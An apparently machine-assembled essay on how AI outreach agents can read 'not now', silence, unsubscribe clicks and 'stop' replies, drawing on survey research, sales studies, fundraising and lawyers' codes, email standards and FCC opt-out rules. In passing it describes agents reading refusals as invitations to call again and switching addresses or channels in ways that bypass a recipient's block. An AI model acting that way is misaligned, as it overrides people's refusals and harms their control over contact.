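Two of the better reasons for calling a refuser again also mostly don't apply to email. An invitation can explain the whole request at once, so a researcher who replies has usually had the chance to learn what she is declining. Her address is also normally hers alone, so a second email would reach the same person, as the task force says a second call to a mobile phone almost certainly will. Sending the second email from another agent under another name wouldn't make it a new request, because the same user would be asking the same person.

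Survey researchers' practices for recording refusals apply to AI agents better than their success rates for asking again, most of which come from calls to landlines. An agent can store the recipient's exact words, its interpretation of them and its next step separately, so that "follow up in March" never replaces "I don't think I can manage it". Whoever runs the agent can also have the reply classified by a person or a separate model that isn't responsible for filling the slot. That wouldn't remove every error, but it would reduce the incentive to read a refusal as a request for another call.

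The task force's limit on repeated attempts matters more for an agent than for a survey. Trained interviewers are scarce, so a survey organisation has to choose which refusers to pursue. An agent doesn't have that constraint, so it has little reason to stop after a second refusal unless someone gives it a limit.

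## What does "not now" permit?

When the flood researcher puts off an invitation, she may name a date, set a condition, suggest someone else or only explain why she can't come. These details are a better guide to the agent's next step than how friendly she sounds, because they show whose turn it is to act. If she writes "ask me after March", the agent can email her in April. But if she writes "I'll think about it", it is her turn to reply, and an email two days later would rush her.

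| What the reply contains | Example | Who acts next | What a single return would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | "After March would be easier" | The agent, once March is over | One email in April about the same talk |
| A condition the sender can check | "Only if I can do it by video" | The agent, if the organiser can arrange it | One email offering a video link |
| A condition only she can check | "When we have budget" | The researcher | None, unless the organiser can pay her costs |
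| A redirection | "Ask my colleague in Delft" | The agent, but only towards the colleague | A first invitation to him and nothing more to her |
| A bare excuse | "I'm too busy" | The researcher | None for this talk |
| A vague welcome | "Sounds interesting, I'll think about it" | The researcher, until the organiser has to decide | One email giving the real deadline |

### Staying within what she said

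Even when a refusal comes with a date, senders tend to bring it forward. Humă and Stokoe (2020), in *The anatomy of first-time and subsequent business-to-business ‘cold’ calls*, analysed 150 recorded sales calls from three British suppliers of printers and phone systems. In one, a salesperson asked when a company would next review its printer contract, and the person who answered guessed "about two years". The salesperson turned this into autumn 2017, asked whether it might be sooner, and then proposed getting in touch in about twelve months. The other person said only that it would "still be the case", which Humă and Stokoe point out confirmed the review but not the timing. An agent can avoid bringing a vague date forward by choosing the later interpretation.

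When a refusal depends on a condition, it matters most who can tell that the condition has been met. The researcher will know when she has a travel budget, but the agent can't see her accounts and could find out only by asking, which would mean approaching her again about the same matter. If the organiser can pay her fare, the agent can fairly send one email offering that, because she said money was what would have to change.

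If the researcher replies "Ask my colleague in Delft," the agent should stop inviting her. It can write to the colleague, but he hasn't agreed to anything, so he should get an ordinary first invitation. The agent may mention that she suggested him, but not that she endorses the conference. If he declines, the agent still has no reason to contact her again.

A vague welcome is harder to handle because the organiser can't wait indefinitely for an answer. One email shortly before the programme closes can give the deadline and say that no reply will mean the invitee can't come, so she can refuse without having to write back. The deadline has to be real, because an invented one would only pressure her.

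The email also shouldn't overstate the researcher's first answer. In another of Humă and Stokoe's calls, a salesperson reminded a Mr Gupta that he had asked for details and planned to discuss them with senior colleagues. She asked where they were "in terms of the conversation" and requested a meeting. When he didn't answer at once, she added an offer of help and a looser date, and he agreed. Humă and Stokoe argue that recounting the earlier call strengthened her claim to ask for a meeting. Opening an email with "As we discussed" can strengthen an agent's claim in the same way, even if the researcher only promised to think about it.

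### Is the reason a courtesy or a condition?

Since the stated reason may be only an excuse, an agent should look at what else the recipient wrote. These tests are rules of thumb:

- **Does the reason have an end?** "I'm swamped" explains a refusal. "I'm swamped until 14 February" also tells the sender when the explanation runs out.
- **Does it fit the request?** A January workload is an odd reason to decline a talk in June. The mismatch suggests politeness, but it doesn't prove it, since talks take time to prepare and overworked people turn down almost everything.
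- **Who mentioned a later time?** A date that the recipient volunteers counts for more than one she accepted because the agent proposed it.
- **Did she take on any work?** Asking about the length of the talk or offering another day takes some effort and prolongs the exchange. "Send me some details" leaves the work to the sender and may be a way of getting rid of them.

A request for delay can be a way of resisting. In *Resistance in business-to-business “cold” sales calls*, Humă and Stokoe (2023) studied 159 calls in which salespeople sought an appointment. They identified two ways people resisted, "blocks" and "stalls", while trying to end the call or delay the appointment.

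If the recipient volunteers a date or condition, and the agent can tell when the date has come or the condition has been met, the agent may contact her once more at that point. Even if she was only being polite, she told the sender when to return, and the sender can fairly rely on that. If she gives only an excuse, she hasn't told the sender to return, even if the excuse is true.

### Why people who refuse once often agree later

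People can badly underestimate how often someone who has just refused them will agree to another request. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014), 19 Stanford students each approached 15 strangers who were walking towards a post office. The students asked each stranger to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. They expected 18% of the people who refused the questionnaire to take the letter, but 43% did. Only 33% of the strangers had agreed to the questionnaire.

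One interpretation is that a refusal depends on its circumstances. Someone with no time for a questionnaire may still be happy to carry a letter up to 50 yards out of their way, and someone who is busy in January may be free in April. If so, a person who gives up after one no will miss help that others would gladly have given. Newark and colleagues emphasise this loss, and Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Researchers* (2013) used the finding to advise people to ask for help more readily.

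Newark and colleagues instead attribute the result to the discomfort of refusing someone twice, which askers overlook. They had 116 people imagine being asked to host someone for a weekend, then being asked by the same person for help moving house. Participants who imagined refusing the first request rated the discomfort of refusing the second at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.86 for those who imagined agreeing to the first. But in a similar study, in which people recalled a real favour, discomfort was lower after a refusal than after a yes (4.21 against 4.89). The evidence is therefore stronger that refusing a second time is uncomfortable than that an earlier refusal makes it more so.

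The experiment with the letters doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers didn't measure discomfort or ask any strangers only to post the letter, so 43% might have taken it even without the first request. The second request was also for a different favour and came almost immediately, whereas an agent that sends the June invitation again in March would be repeating the same request after a delay. Newark and colleagues suggest that repeating nearly the same request may seem rude, which would make it easier to refuse. They leave the effects of delay and of stated reasons to later research.

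If discomfort produces some of the later acceptances, a yes is weak evidence that the first no was provisional. Suppose 100 people decline an invitation, and 30 of them would welcome another while 70 have made up their minds. The agent asks them all again. If 80% of the 30 and 10% of the 70 accept, the agent gets 31 acceptances, 24 of them from people whose first no was provisional. Now suppose awkwardness leads 40% of the 70 to accept. Acceptances rise to 52, but 28 of them come from people who meant their refusal.

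The students' pessimism is probably a useful restraint, because people who expect another no are less likely to ask again. An agent that learned only the true acceptance rate would lack it.

### What sellers, fundraisers and lawyers may do after a no

Sales advice often treats the first no as an obstacle. In *Handling Early Resistance on Your Smart Calls*, O'Reilly calls "I'm not interested" a conditioned reflex and tells callers to keep the other person talking. That advice may suit someone who has heard only an opening sentence, but not someone who has read a full invitation.

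Social Media Today's *Are You Persistent or Pushy* reports a senior buyer's view that motive separates persistence from pushiness. On this view, sellers who press after a no are pushy if they do it to make a sale that day, but persistent if they do it because the buyer really needs the product. But sellers judge their own motives, and they can easily convince themselves that people need what they sell. An agent would likewise count as persistent whenever its user believed the conference was worth attending.

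*Push or Nudge* relies on customers' perceptions instead. It distinguishes aggressive pressure, which damages trust and satisfaction, from directive pressure, which customers may find helpful. The article recommends adding its measure to customer satisfaction surveys, but those surveys would miss many of the people who refused and never became customers.

Professional codes set firmer limits, though they differ on what ends contact. The World Federation of Direct Selling Associations' *Global Code of Ethics* (2025) sets minimum standards for national associations whose members sell in homes, online and at parties. It requires sellers to stop a presentation immediately when the consumer asks, and to make contact only in a reasonable manner and at reasonable hours. Its consumer rules don't cover whether or when the seller may come back.

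The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, sets more detailed rules for charity fundraisers in the UK. A street fundraiser may take no more than three steps alongside a passer-by and must give up if the person doesn't stop. A phone fundraiser may ask for money up to three times in one call, so declining the first request doesn't necessarily end the conversation. But fundraisers must end it if asked, and they may not be unreasonably persistent. Charities must not send fundraising messages to people who have indicated they don't want them, and must be able to justify how often they contact everyone else.

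The limit of three requests doesn't transfer well to email. Three requests in one call interrupt the person once, and she can hang up, while three emails interrupt her three times. Another of the code's rules is more useful for interpreting "not now". It requires the fundraiser to check at the start of a call that the person is happy to talk then. Someone who answers that question with "not now" is talking about timing, but someone who says it in reply to a full invitation may be declining the invitation itself.

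The code also bars people collecting donations in public from trying to make potential donors feel guilty. But a polite second request can cause discomfort unintentionally, so this rule wouldn't prevent every reluctant yes. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Asking for donations without pressuring donors* adds that one person may feel undue pressure from an approach that another is comfortable with. That is a good reason to give recipients an easy way to refuse instead of trusting the sender's sense of what is polite.

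The rule for US lawyers is stricter about a person's wish to be left alone. The American Bar Association's *Information About Legal Services* says that a lawyer may not solicit someone who "has made known to the lawyer a desire not to be solicited". The rule doesn't require particular words and sets no date after which the lawyer may try again. It applies even to people whom the lawyer could otherwise approach, such as former clients. It also covers messages sent on a lawyer's behalf, so a lawyer couldn't avoid it by using an assistant or an agent. The Minnesota Legislature publishes a state rule with the same wording. But the rule covers only offers to people who the lawyer knows, or should know, need legal help in a particular matter, and it protects them only from that lawyer.

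None of these codes bans all future contact just because someone has declined one offer. The fundraising code and the lawyers' rule ban it once a person has shown that she doesn't want further approaches, which "Please don't write again" clearly does and "Not now, I'm swamped" doesn't. The second reply still doesn't entitle the organiser's agent to repeat the June invitation, because these codes set minimum standards and a sender can meet them while being a nuisance.

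### Deciding about "Not now, I'm swamped"

The word "now" suggests that another time might suit the researcher, but she gave no date and no condition that the agent could check. She didn't ask a question or propose an alternative, and her January workload only partly explains why she can't speak in June. The agent should treat her reply as a bare excuse and leave it to her to raise the June talk again.

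The agent can send one short reply thanking her, saying that the organiser will invite someone else, and telling her how to get in touch if her plans change. The reply shouldn't ask her anything. The agent should then invite another flood researcher and set no reminder for March.

This approach will lose some speakers. The survey results suggest that some people who say they are too busy agree when asked again, and the researcher might have been one of them. But she can still reply to the thank-you email if she does want to speak. An organiser who can't find anyone else has more to lose by stopping, but that doesn't change what the researcher said. Whether high stakes could justify acting on a doubtful reading is a separate question about the consequences of error.

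The agent may send her one invitation to next year's conference, because it is a new event and she declined only one talk, without asking the organiser to stop writing. Moving the June talk to July wouldn't make it a new event. The invitation should be easy to decline and shouldn't suggest that she half-agreed the year before. If she replies with another bare excuse, the agent should leave any future contact to her.

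If her original reply had been "Not now, I'm swamped until my grant goes in on 14 February", the agent could have asked once more about June after that date. She might have added the date only to be kind, but the agent could fairly have taken her at her word.

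## What does silence mean, and how many follow-ups does it allow?

Silence doesn't show that someone has read the invitation, whereas a reply of "not now" does. Suppose the organiser's agent emailed the flood researcher in early January and has heard nothing a week later. Her spam filter may have caught the email, or she may not have got to it yet. She may have read it and forgotten to answer. She may still be deciding, perhaps because she is waiting to hear about a grant. Or she may have decided not to come and ignored the email to avoid writing an excuse.

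The right response to silence depends on the reason for it. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but it rushes someone who is still deciding and bothers someone who has already decided to say no. If a filter caught the first email, it will probably catch the reminder too.

*Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019) studied how people set emails aside to deal with later. It cites earlier work by Alrashed and colleagues showing that people return to some emails several times and never return to others. It also cites a study of Yahoo Mail by Castro and colleagues, in which deleting an email unread was one of the most common things people did. Someone who deletes an email unread has rejected it based on the sender and subject line, without learning what it asked for.

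Dutwin and colleagues explain that under AAPOR's rules, survey organisations classify an unanswered web survey as "unknown eligibility" rather than as a refusal, because they usually can't tell whether the invitation arrived. The task force still suspects that many of these people are refusing when the email addresses are good. If someone opens the survey's website and leaves without starting, the case counts as a refusal unless there is doubt about whether the person was eligible, because the visit shows that contact happened, just as a silent hang-up shows that someone answered the phone. An agent could likewise record "no reply" separately from "declined".

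### How quickly do replies arrive?

How much an agent can infer from silence depends on how long people normally take to reply. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) measured reply times for about two million Yahoo Mail users. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The average reply time was over 19 hours because a few replies came very late.

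These figures are more than a decade old and describe people who knew each other. To exclude spam and automatic mail, the researchers kept only pairs who had each sent the other at least five replies. People usually take longer to answer a stranger's invitation to give a talk, so an agent that gave up after a day would often be giving up too soon. Web surveys may be a closer comparison. *The effects of a special sequential mixed-mode design, and reminders* cites Hoonakker and Carayon's observation that most web survey responses arrive within three days.

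Some patterns that Kooti and colleagues found may apply more widely than the exact times. People were slower to answer emails that arrived at night or at the weekend, and longer emails generally took longer to answer. On days when people received more email, they answered a smaller share of it and wrote less, but they didn't take longer and may even have been faster. This suggests that people with a heavy workload mostly skip replies rather than delay them. If the flood researcher really is overloaded, waiting another month probably won't help much.

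### How silence changes the odds

A short calculation shows what an agent can infer from silence. Let p be the share of recipients who would reply eventually, and let F be the fraction of those replies that arrive by time t. By then a share pF of all recipients have replied, so 1 − pF are still silent. The silent group includes p(1 − F) whose replies are on the way. The chance that a silent recipient will still reply is therefore

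p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

Suppose the agent invites 1,000 people by email. Of these, 300 would eventually reply, including those who write back to say no, 500 read the email and silently decline, and 200 never see it. Suppose also that 90% of the replies have arrived by the time the agent checks, so F = 0.9. These numbers are invented to show the method.

When the agent checks, 270 people have replied and 730 haven't. Of those 730, 500 have declined (68%), 200 never saw the email (27%) and 30 will still reply (4%). Before sending anything, the agent would have put the chance that any given person would silently decline at 50%.

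The agent then writes to all 730 again. Assume that half of the 200 who missed the first email see the second, and that they respond as the people who saw the first one did. Of these 100 people, 37 or 38 would eventually reply, about 34 of them by the next check. Another 27 replies come from the 30 people who were going to answer anyway. That makes 61 replies, or about 8% of the 730. The chance that a person who is still silent has declined is now 84%. On the same assumptions, a third email would get replies from about 3% of the people it was sent to, and the chance that a person who stayed silent had declined would rise to 92%.

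The 8% overstates how useful the second email was, because 27 of the 61 replies would have come without it. The second email produced about 34 replies, some of them refusals, while 500 copies went to people who had already decided against the invitation, or roughly 15 unwanted reminders for each reply gained.

The result depends heavily on who the recipients are, as the table shows. All the table's inputs are again assumptions, and the last column is still based on the assumption that half of those who missed the first email see the second.

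| Recipients | Would reply / decline silently / never see it | F | Silent person has declined | Never saw it | Will still reply | Reply to a second email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30 / 50 / 20% | 0.9 | 68% | 27% | 4% | 8% |
| The same people, checked too early | 30 / 50 / 20% | 0.5 | 59% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| People who know the user | 60 / 20 / 20% | 0.9 | 43% | 43% | 13% | 26% |
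| Strangers on a sales list | 5 / 75 / 20% | 0.9 | 79% | 21% | 0.5% | 1% |
| People behind strict spam filters | 30 / 20 / 50% | 0.9 | 27% | 68% | 4% | 22% |

The calculation leaves out people who read the first email and forgot it. If 100 of the 500 supposed decliners had only forgotten, and half of those 100 answered the reminder, its reply rate would be 15% instead of 8%. So the case for a reminder depends a good deal on how common forgetting is, which the agent can't observe.

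An operator with good records can use past replies to estimate p and F, but not how many silent people declined and how many never saw the email, because neither group replied. If an agent reports a 68% chance of a decline, that figure therefore depends on an assumption about the split.

### When the email may not have arrived

The last row of the table overstates how much a second email helps. If a filter caught the first message, it will probably catch another from the same address with similar wording. If none of the 200 people who missed the first email in the original example see the second, the reminder gains no replies, and the chance that a silent person has declined rises only from 68% to 71%. The agent could send five more emails and still not know whether the researcher had seen any of them.

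It is more useful for the agent to check whether it has the right address. It can look for a bounce notice and compare the address with the one on the researcher's university page. It can also ask the organiser to write from a personal account, or to ask a mutual colleague whether the address is current. The University of Utah's institutional review board (IRB), the American term for a research ethics board, has a similar rule for research invitations in *Recruitment Methods* (2026). If an email bounces, researchers should try another email address or a postal address before they telephone.

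Silence on one channel isn't always a settled refusal, because people may still reply on another. *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys* describes surveys of American doctors in which the first emailed questionnaire had a response rate of nearly 20%, and the eighth reminder added about one percentage point. The researchers then wrote by post to doctors who hadn't answered any of the nine emails. Two mailings raised the response rate by 16 points, and a final one in a hand-addressed envelope raised it by another 10. Some of the doctors who then replied may never have seen the emails, and others may prefer paper.

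An agent could easily misuse that result by moving to text messages, LinkedIn and the telephone whenever an email goes unanswered. To someone who read the first email and chose not to reply, each message on a new channel is another attempt. A message on a second channel should therefore count as the agent's one reminder, in place of a second email.

Senders often use open-tracking to find out whether an email was read. It hides a tiny image in the email and records when the recipient's device downloads it. This record is unreliable. Apple's mail program can download such images in the background whether or not anyone reads the message, and security software may open links to check them. Other programs block images, so an email that someone has read can appear unopened. Read receipts are also unreliable, because many mail programs ignore requests for them or let the recipient refuse.

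Even a reliable sign that someone has seen an email would often be a reason not to send another. If the agent knew that a silent person in the example had seen the invitation, it could rule out the 200 who hadn't. That leaves 500 people who declined and 30 who will still reply, so the chance that the person has declined rises from 68% to 94%, though it would be somewhat lower if some people forgot to reply. Someone who opened the email and didn't answer is more likely to have declined than someone who may never have seen it, even though a salesperson may take an "opened" mark as a sign of interest and a reason to write again.

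### What do reminders achieve?

In surveys, a first reminder often brings in many more responses. *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* describes a large Danish survey in which 21% of people responded before a reminder at 14 days and another 10% responded after it. The paper suggests that one reminder may increase the number of responses by about half. In a smaller Danish study, *Self-reported data in environmental health studies*, 39% of all responses came after at least one reminder.

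These figures overstate the effect, because some people who answered after a reminder would have answered anyway. They also come from health surveys, which people may see as more worthwhile than a stranger's sales offer. But increases of this size are hard to explain if nearly everyone who stays silent has made a firm decision.

Later reminders are sometimes as effective as the first. *Mixed Delivery Mode Reminder Strategy to Tackle Low Participation in an e-Cohort*, a French trial, found that each of three reminders raised completion by about 3%. It contrasts this with a Belgian study of 15,651 students, in which the gains fell from 10.3% to 8.6% and then 6.1%.

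People who respond late may also be less committed. *To Remind or Not to Remind During Recruitment?* reports on a German health panel that invited 50,045 people by post. The first letter recruited 4.4% of them, and the reminder recruited 2.5% of those who hadn't responded. By the fourth questionnaire, 67.3% of the early recruits were still taking part, compared with 43.3% of the late ones. Each late recruit also cost 79% more. The paper recommends a single invitation for similar studies with low participation. A speaker who agreed to an event only after the organiser sent a reminder might likewise be more likely to withdraw, though the panel can't show that.

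None of these surveys measured how much the reminder bothered the people who stayed silent. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, tried to measure this with 17,391 past donors to a Danish charity. Everyone received an email asking for a donation within ten days, and a randomly chosen half received a reminder a week later. Among those who got no reminder, 0.35% gave (30 people) and 2.14% unsubscribed (186). Among those who got one, 0.53% gave (46) and 3.67% unsubscribed (318). The reminded half therefore had 16 more donors and 132 more people who unsubscribed, about eight for each extra donor. The difference in donors could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but the difference in unsubscribing almost certainly wasn't.

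Damgaard and Gravert used a second experiment to estimate that a reminder cost each person who didn't give the equivalent of $2.35 in annoyance, guilt and lost time. They estimated that the charity gained $0.18 per person reminded, after subtracting later donations lost from people who had unsubscribed. The $2.35 depends on a model of how people decide whether to unsubscribe, so it is much less certain than the counts. The people reminded were also past donors to a well-known charity, and strangers might be more annoyed or might just ignore the email. Still, a user who looked only at the 16 extra gifts would have thought the reminder was a clear success.

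The same experiment also gives some support for sending reminders. Nearly all the gifts came on the day of an email or the day after, and people who received no reminder gave almost nothing later in the period. People who don't act on an email right away rarely seem to return to it, so some of them probably forget.

### How many attempts do ethics boards allow?

Universities limit follow-ups because researchers also write to people who never asked to hear from them. The Utah board considers one reminder a reasonable plan, about 7 days after an email or 14 days after a letter. Researchers must justify anything beyond that. The board also tells them to mention the planned follow-up in the first message, and suggests giving people an easy way to decline before the reminder comes.

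Other boards allow slightly more. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *3.6 Subject Recruitment Through Direct Invitation* (2025) permits three invitations to a given study, counting phone, post and email together, unless the board approves more. Researchers may send emails no more than once a week and must stop inviting a patient to the study if that patient declines. An archived policy from the Medical University of South Carolina usually allows three attempts to reach people who haven't opted out after an initial letter, and warns that the public could see many attempts as harassment. The UW–Madison IRB's *Recruitment Guidelines* set no number and leave the board to judge each study.

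Advice on survey methods can be more aggressive. Hoonakker and Carayon recommend at least three reminders, three days apart, because people reply to web surveys quickly. Quick replies do show that a sender needn't wait a month before writing again, but not that the people who are still silent would welcome three more emails. The ethics boards have to consider those people, while a researcher trying to raise a response rate can overlook them.

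### Do most sales need five follow-ups?

Sales advice commonly claims that 80% of sales happen only after at least five follow-ups. Clay, in *Why you must follow up leads*, says that "different studies" have repeatedly found this, but he names none of them. He recommends a "five nos" strategy, in which a business stays in contact until each prospect has said "no", "not now" or "not yet" at least five times. An agent following this advice would keep contacting someone who had already said "no" four times.

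The claim often comes with a list of figures: 2% of sales on the first contact, 3% on the second, 5% on the third, 10% on the fourth and 80% on the fifth to twelfth. Minton (2009), in *Why 12 is the Magic Number in Your Marketing Plan*, told estate agents that the National Sales Executive Association had "recently reported" them. He concluded that 90% of sales come after the fifth follow-up, which doesn't match his list. VentureBeat's *These incredible sales stats everyone cites are actually completely false* said that the figures were invented and the association didn't exist.

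The association did exist. It is now called Sales & Marketing Executives International, and SMEI's *Sales Statistics* describes a search of its own archives. In 1942, the association's chapter on Long Island, New York, asked its members how many calls they made for each sale. Fewer than 40 people took part. SMEI says that the results have been copied across the internet ever since, and advises readers to check who did such research, when, and with how large a sample. So the claim does seem to have a source, but it is a small survey of salespeople from more than 80 years ago. (A forum post, *I am looking for the source of a famous sales statistic*, mentions other attributions, including the publisher McGraw-Hill, but its writer couldn't find a study behind any of them.)

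Velocify's *Definitive Sales Call Statistics* (2018) gives very different figures, based on millions of sales leads. Among leads that became customers, salespeople had reached 51% on the first call and 95% within six. Velocify recommends six attempts, though it had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold software for managing such calls. Its figures count calls made before anyone answered, mostly to people who had asked about a product, so they don't support writing six times to a stranger who may have read the first email and ignored it.

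Even if the 1942 percentages were accurate, they would only describe when sales happened and would leave out everyone who never bought, so they wouldn't show that a fifth email is likely to succeed. Suppose a company contacts 1,000 people and makes ten sales, two within the first four contacts and eight between the fifth and the twelfth. Then 80% of its sales came on the fifth contact or later, but those eight sales took almost 8,000 further contacts, because the company had to contact nearly everyone another eight times. A user who believes the claim can now have an agent send that many messages cheaply.

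### One reminder or none?

The best argument for one reminder is that people lose or forget emails they would have wanted to answer. A reminder takes a few seconds to ignore, and without it, a researcher who would have enjoyed the conference may never hear about it. The survey results suggest that this happens often enough to make a first reminder worthwhile.

The argument for sending no follow-ups is that silence is one of the easiest ways to refuse. If every unanswered email brings a reminder, a person who wants to decline must either write a refusal or ignore the sender twice. Reminders from different senders also add up. Jeff Sebo received an estimated 40 emails from agents in one week. If each agent had followed up once, he would have received 80.

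An agent should choose between them based on the likely share of replies. In the worked example, for each reply it gained, the reminder bothered about 15 people who had declined. For the sales list, where we assume only 5% would ever reply, it would bother about 133 per reply. An agent writing to strangers in bulk should therefore treat silence as final. One reminder is easier to defend when the user has chosen the recipient for a specific reason and has a real deadline, as the conference organiser does.

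The organiser's agent can also make the researcher's silence easier to interpret by saying in its first email that it will write once more in ten days and that she is welcome to ignore both messages if she can't come. There is some evidence that announcing the plan helps. In Damgaard and Gravert's second experiment, people told to expect only one email from the charity in the next three months unsubscribed 39% less often than people told to expect one a month, and were just as likely to give.

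The reminder should be short, repeat the date, and not suggest that the researcher owes anyone an answer. If she doesn't reply to that either, the agent should stop asking about June. She may not have seen either email, but the organiser can invite someone else without knowing whether she saw them.

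## What do an unsubscribe click and a "stop" reply refuse, and for how long?

A sender learns more from an unsubscribe click than from silence, because somebody has acted on the message. But if the flood researcher clicks "Unsubscribe" in the organiser's reminder, the organiser's agent can't tell from the click whether she is declining the June talk, every future conference or anything else it might send. A one-word text saying "stop" is just as unclear. Engineers, mail companies and lawmakers have each set different rules for what these refusals cover.

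### What happens when someone clicks "Unsubscribe"?

Every email has a header, a block of technical information that most people never see. Since 1998, the internet standard RFC 2369 has let senders include a header line called List-Unsubscribe, which contains a web address, an email address or both. Gmail and other mail programs use this line to show their own unsubscribe button near the sender's name.

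A sender's server can't reliably tell whether a person or a security scanner has opened a web address in that line. If opening the link were enough to unsubscribe someone, a scanner could remove people who wanted the emails. Many senders therefore showed a confirmation page, which prevented mail programs from unsubscribing people with one click.

John Levine and Tobias Herkula addressed this problem in a 2017 standard, RFC 8058, which adds a second header line called List-Unsubscribe-Post. Scanners normally send GET requests, which fetch a page, so the standard uses a POST request, which submits data. When the researcher presses the button, her mail program sends a POST request containing "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click", and the sender's server removes her without asking anything further. The standard forbids mail programs from sending this request without the user's consent.

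An agent can therefore treat a one-click request as a person's decision. A visit to an unsubscribe link in the body of the email is weaker evidence, especially if the same visitor opened every other link within seconds of delivery. The agent shouldn't write to ask whether the visit was intentional, because that would send another email to someone who may have refused. Instead, the link can open a web page with a single "confirm" button, which lets the person confirm the request without another message.

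If the header contains an email address instead, the mail program sends a message to it, often with no text except "unsubscribe" in the subject line. An outreach agent that reads its own inbox has to recognise this message as a refusal.

RFC 8058 requires the unsubscribe web address to identify both the recipient and the list she is leaving. The sender creates that address before the email goes out, so the sender decides what counts as a list. For a newsletter, the list is obvious. For an outreach agent, it could be invitations to the June session, everything the organiser sends, or everything that any user sends through the same operator. The researcher sees the same button whichever it is. She never joined a list, so she is unlikely to be choosing between these options. The agent should therefore at least stop all the organiser's emails to her.

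### Preference pages, spam reports and blocks

Some unsubscribe links lead to a preference page, where people can choose which emails they get and how often. If the researcher turns off "event invitations" and leaves "research news" on, she shows what she is refusing more precisely than she could with a one-click unsubscribe. But if she wanted no emails and the page offers only weekly or monthly ones, the sender learns little from her choice. CAN-SPAM, the 2003 US law on commercial email, allows a menu like this only if it includes an option to stop all commercial email from the sender.

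A spam report is harder to interpret. The person may think the message is fraudulent, distrust the unsubscribe link, or find the spam button quicker. In any case, she is unlikely to want another email from that sender. But the sender may never find out who she is. Gmail gives large senders a complaint rate, but no names. Some other mail companies return individual complaints, and an agent can then remove the people who complained from its list.

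Since February 2024, Google has enforced guidelines under which everyone who writes to Gmail accounts should keep the rate of spam reports below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, or three complaints per thousand messages that reach an inbox. A sender that exceeds the limit risks having its mail filtered or rejected. This gives senders a reason to annoy fewer people overall, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing again to those who complained.

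Google also requires bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, to support one-click unsubscribing in their marketing emails and to process requests within two days. Google counts all the mail from one main domain together. If 500 users of an agent service each send ten emails to personal Gmail accounts in a day from the operator's domain, the operator becomes a bulk sender. Complaints about one careless user's emails can also make it harder for the other 499 to reach people.

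A block is even harder for an agent to detect. When a Gmail user blocks an address, Gmail sends later messages from it to the spam folder without telling the sender, so the agent can't distinguish a block from a lack of reply. A block also applies only to that address or phone number, so an agent that switches to another address because its emails go unanswered may bypass the block without knowing it exists.

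| Act | What the person has probably refused | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|
| One-click unsubscribe | Email from this sender, or at least from this list | Who clicked, and for which list |
| Visit to an unsubscribe link, without confirmation | Possibly nothing, since the visitor may be a scanner | Which recipient's link the visitor opened |
| Choice on a preference page | The kinds of email she turned off | Her exact choices |
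| Spam report | Any more email from this sender | Sometimes her address, sometimes only a percentage |
| Block | Anything from this address or number | Usually nothing |
| "Stop" in reply to a text | At least more texts of this kind | Her number and her words |

### Does a refusal need the right word?

The US rules on refusing automated calls and texts changed in autumn 2026. The main law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Its implementing regulation, eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, generally requires callers to have the recipient's consent before using an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the regulation, treats text messages as calls, although Mondaq's *FCC delays revoke all consent rule for robocalls and text messages until* (2026) notes that courts have begun to question this.

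From 2015, the FCC let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way that made their wish clear. It reasoned at the time that letting callers insist on one method would "materially impair" the right to withdraw, according to DLA Piper's *FCC TCPA Rule Lets Businesses Designate An Exclusive Opt-out Method* (2026).

The FCC wrote this approach into its regulations. *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) listed seven replies to a text that always count as a request to stop: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe". The caller also had to act on any other reply that a reasonable person would understand as such a request. A voicemail or email to the company counted too, unless the company could show that this was an unreasonable way to reach it. The FCC expressly refused to let callers name an exclusive method for opting out, because this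 might significantly obstruct people.

On 30 September 2026, the FCC voted 3–0 to reverse that decision (order FCC 26-67). From 25 November, callers may limit opt-outs to one or more of three methods: a spoken or key-press option during a call, a reply text using one of the seven standard expressions, or a website or phone number (National Law Review, 2026). They must clearly disclose the chosen method in every call or text. For a text, "Reply STOP to opt out" is enough, provided that the other six expressions also work. Callers that don't choose a method must honour any reasonable request. Either way, callers have up to ten business days to comply.

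Suppose a text from a pharmacy ends with "Reply STOP to opt out", and a customer answers "Please leave me alone". The 2024 rules would have required the pharmacy to stop texting her, but the new order lets it ignore her reply. Other laws may still apply.

Businesses had argued that free-form requests were expensive to handle and invited contrived lawsuits. BCLP's *FCC final ruling on TCPA opt outs* describes their complaint about customers who buried a short opt-out in the middle of a letter, sent it to an address the company had never offered for opt-outs, and then sued when the calls continued. TCPAWorld's *Massive Change!*, a law firm's commentary, welcomed the proposal as a likely end to frivolous suits over free-form requests.

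The case for an exclusive opt-out method is stronger because a consumer advocacy group, the National Consumer Law Center, also supported one if it was easy, automated and clearly disclosed, according to the FCC's draft *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), published on 9 September. The FCC argues in the draft that an exclusive method would encourage more companies to offer automated opt-outs and would avoid the delays of processing requests by hand. One word that always works may protect people better than a right to choose their own words and then argue in court about what they meant.

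But the exception makes the person being contacted responsible for using the correct form. Someone who has written "Please leave me alone" has good reason to think she has refused, and may not look for instructions at the end of a text she didn't want. Such a broad exception also wasn't needed to deal with contrived letters. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the "any reasonable means" approach and observed that if a company offered an easy way to opt out, a customer who avoided it and chose a more imaginative method might be acting unreasonably. Courts could have rejected the hidden opt-outs on that basis, though companies would still have had to pay to defend the cases.

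### Can a system that reads plain language rely on the exception?

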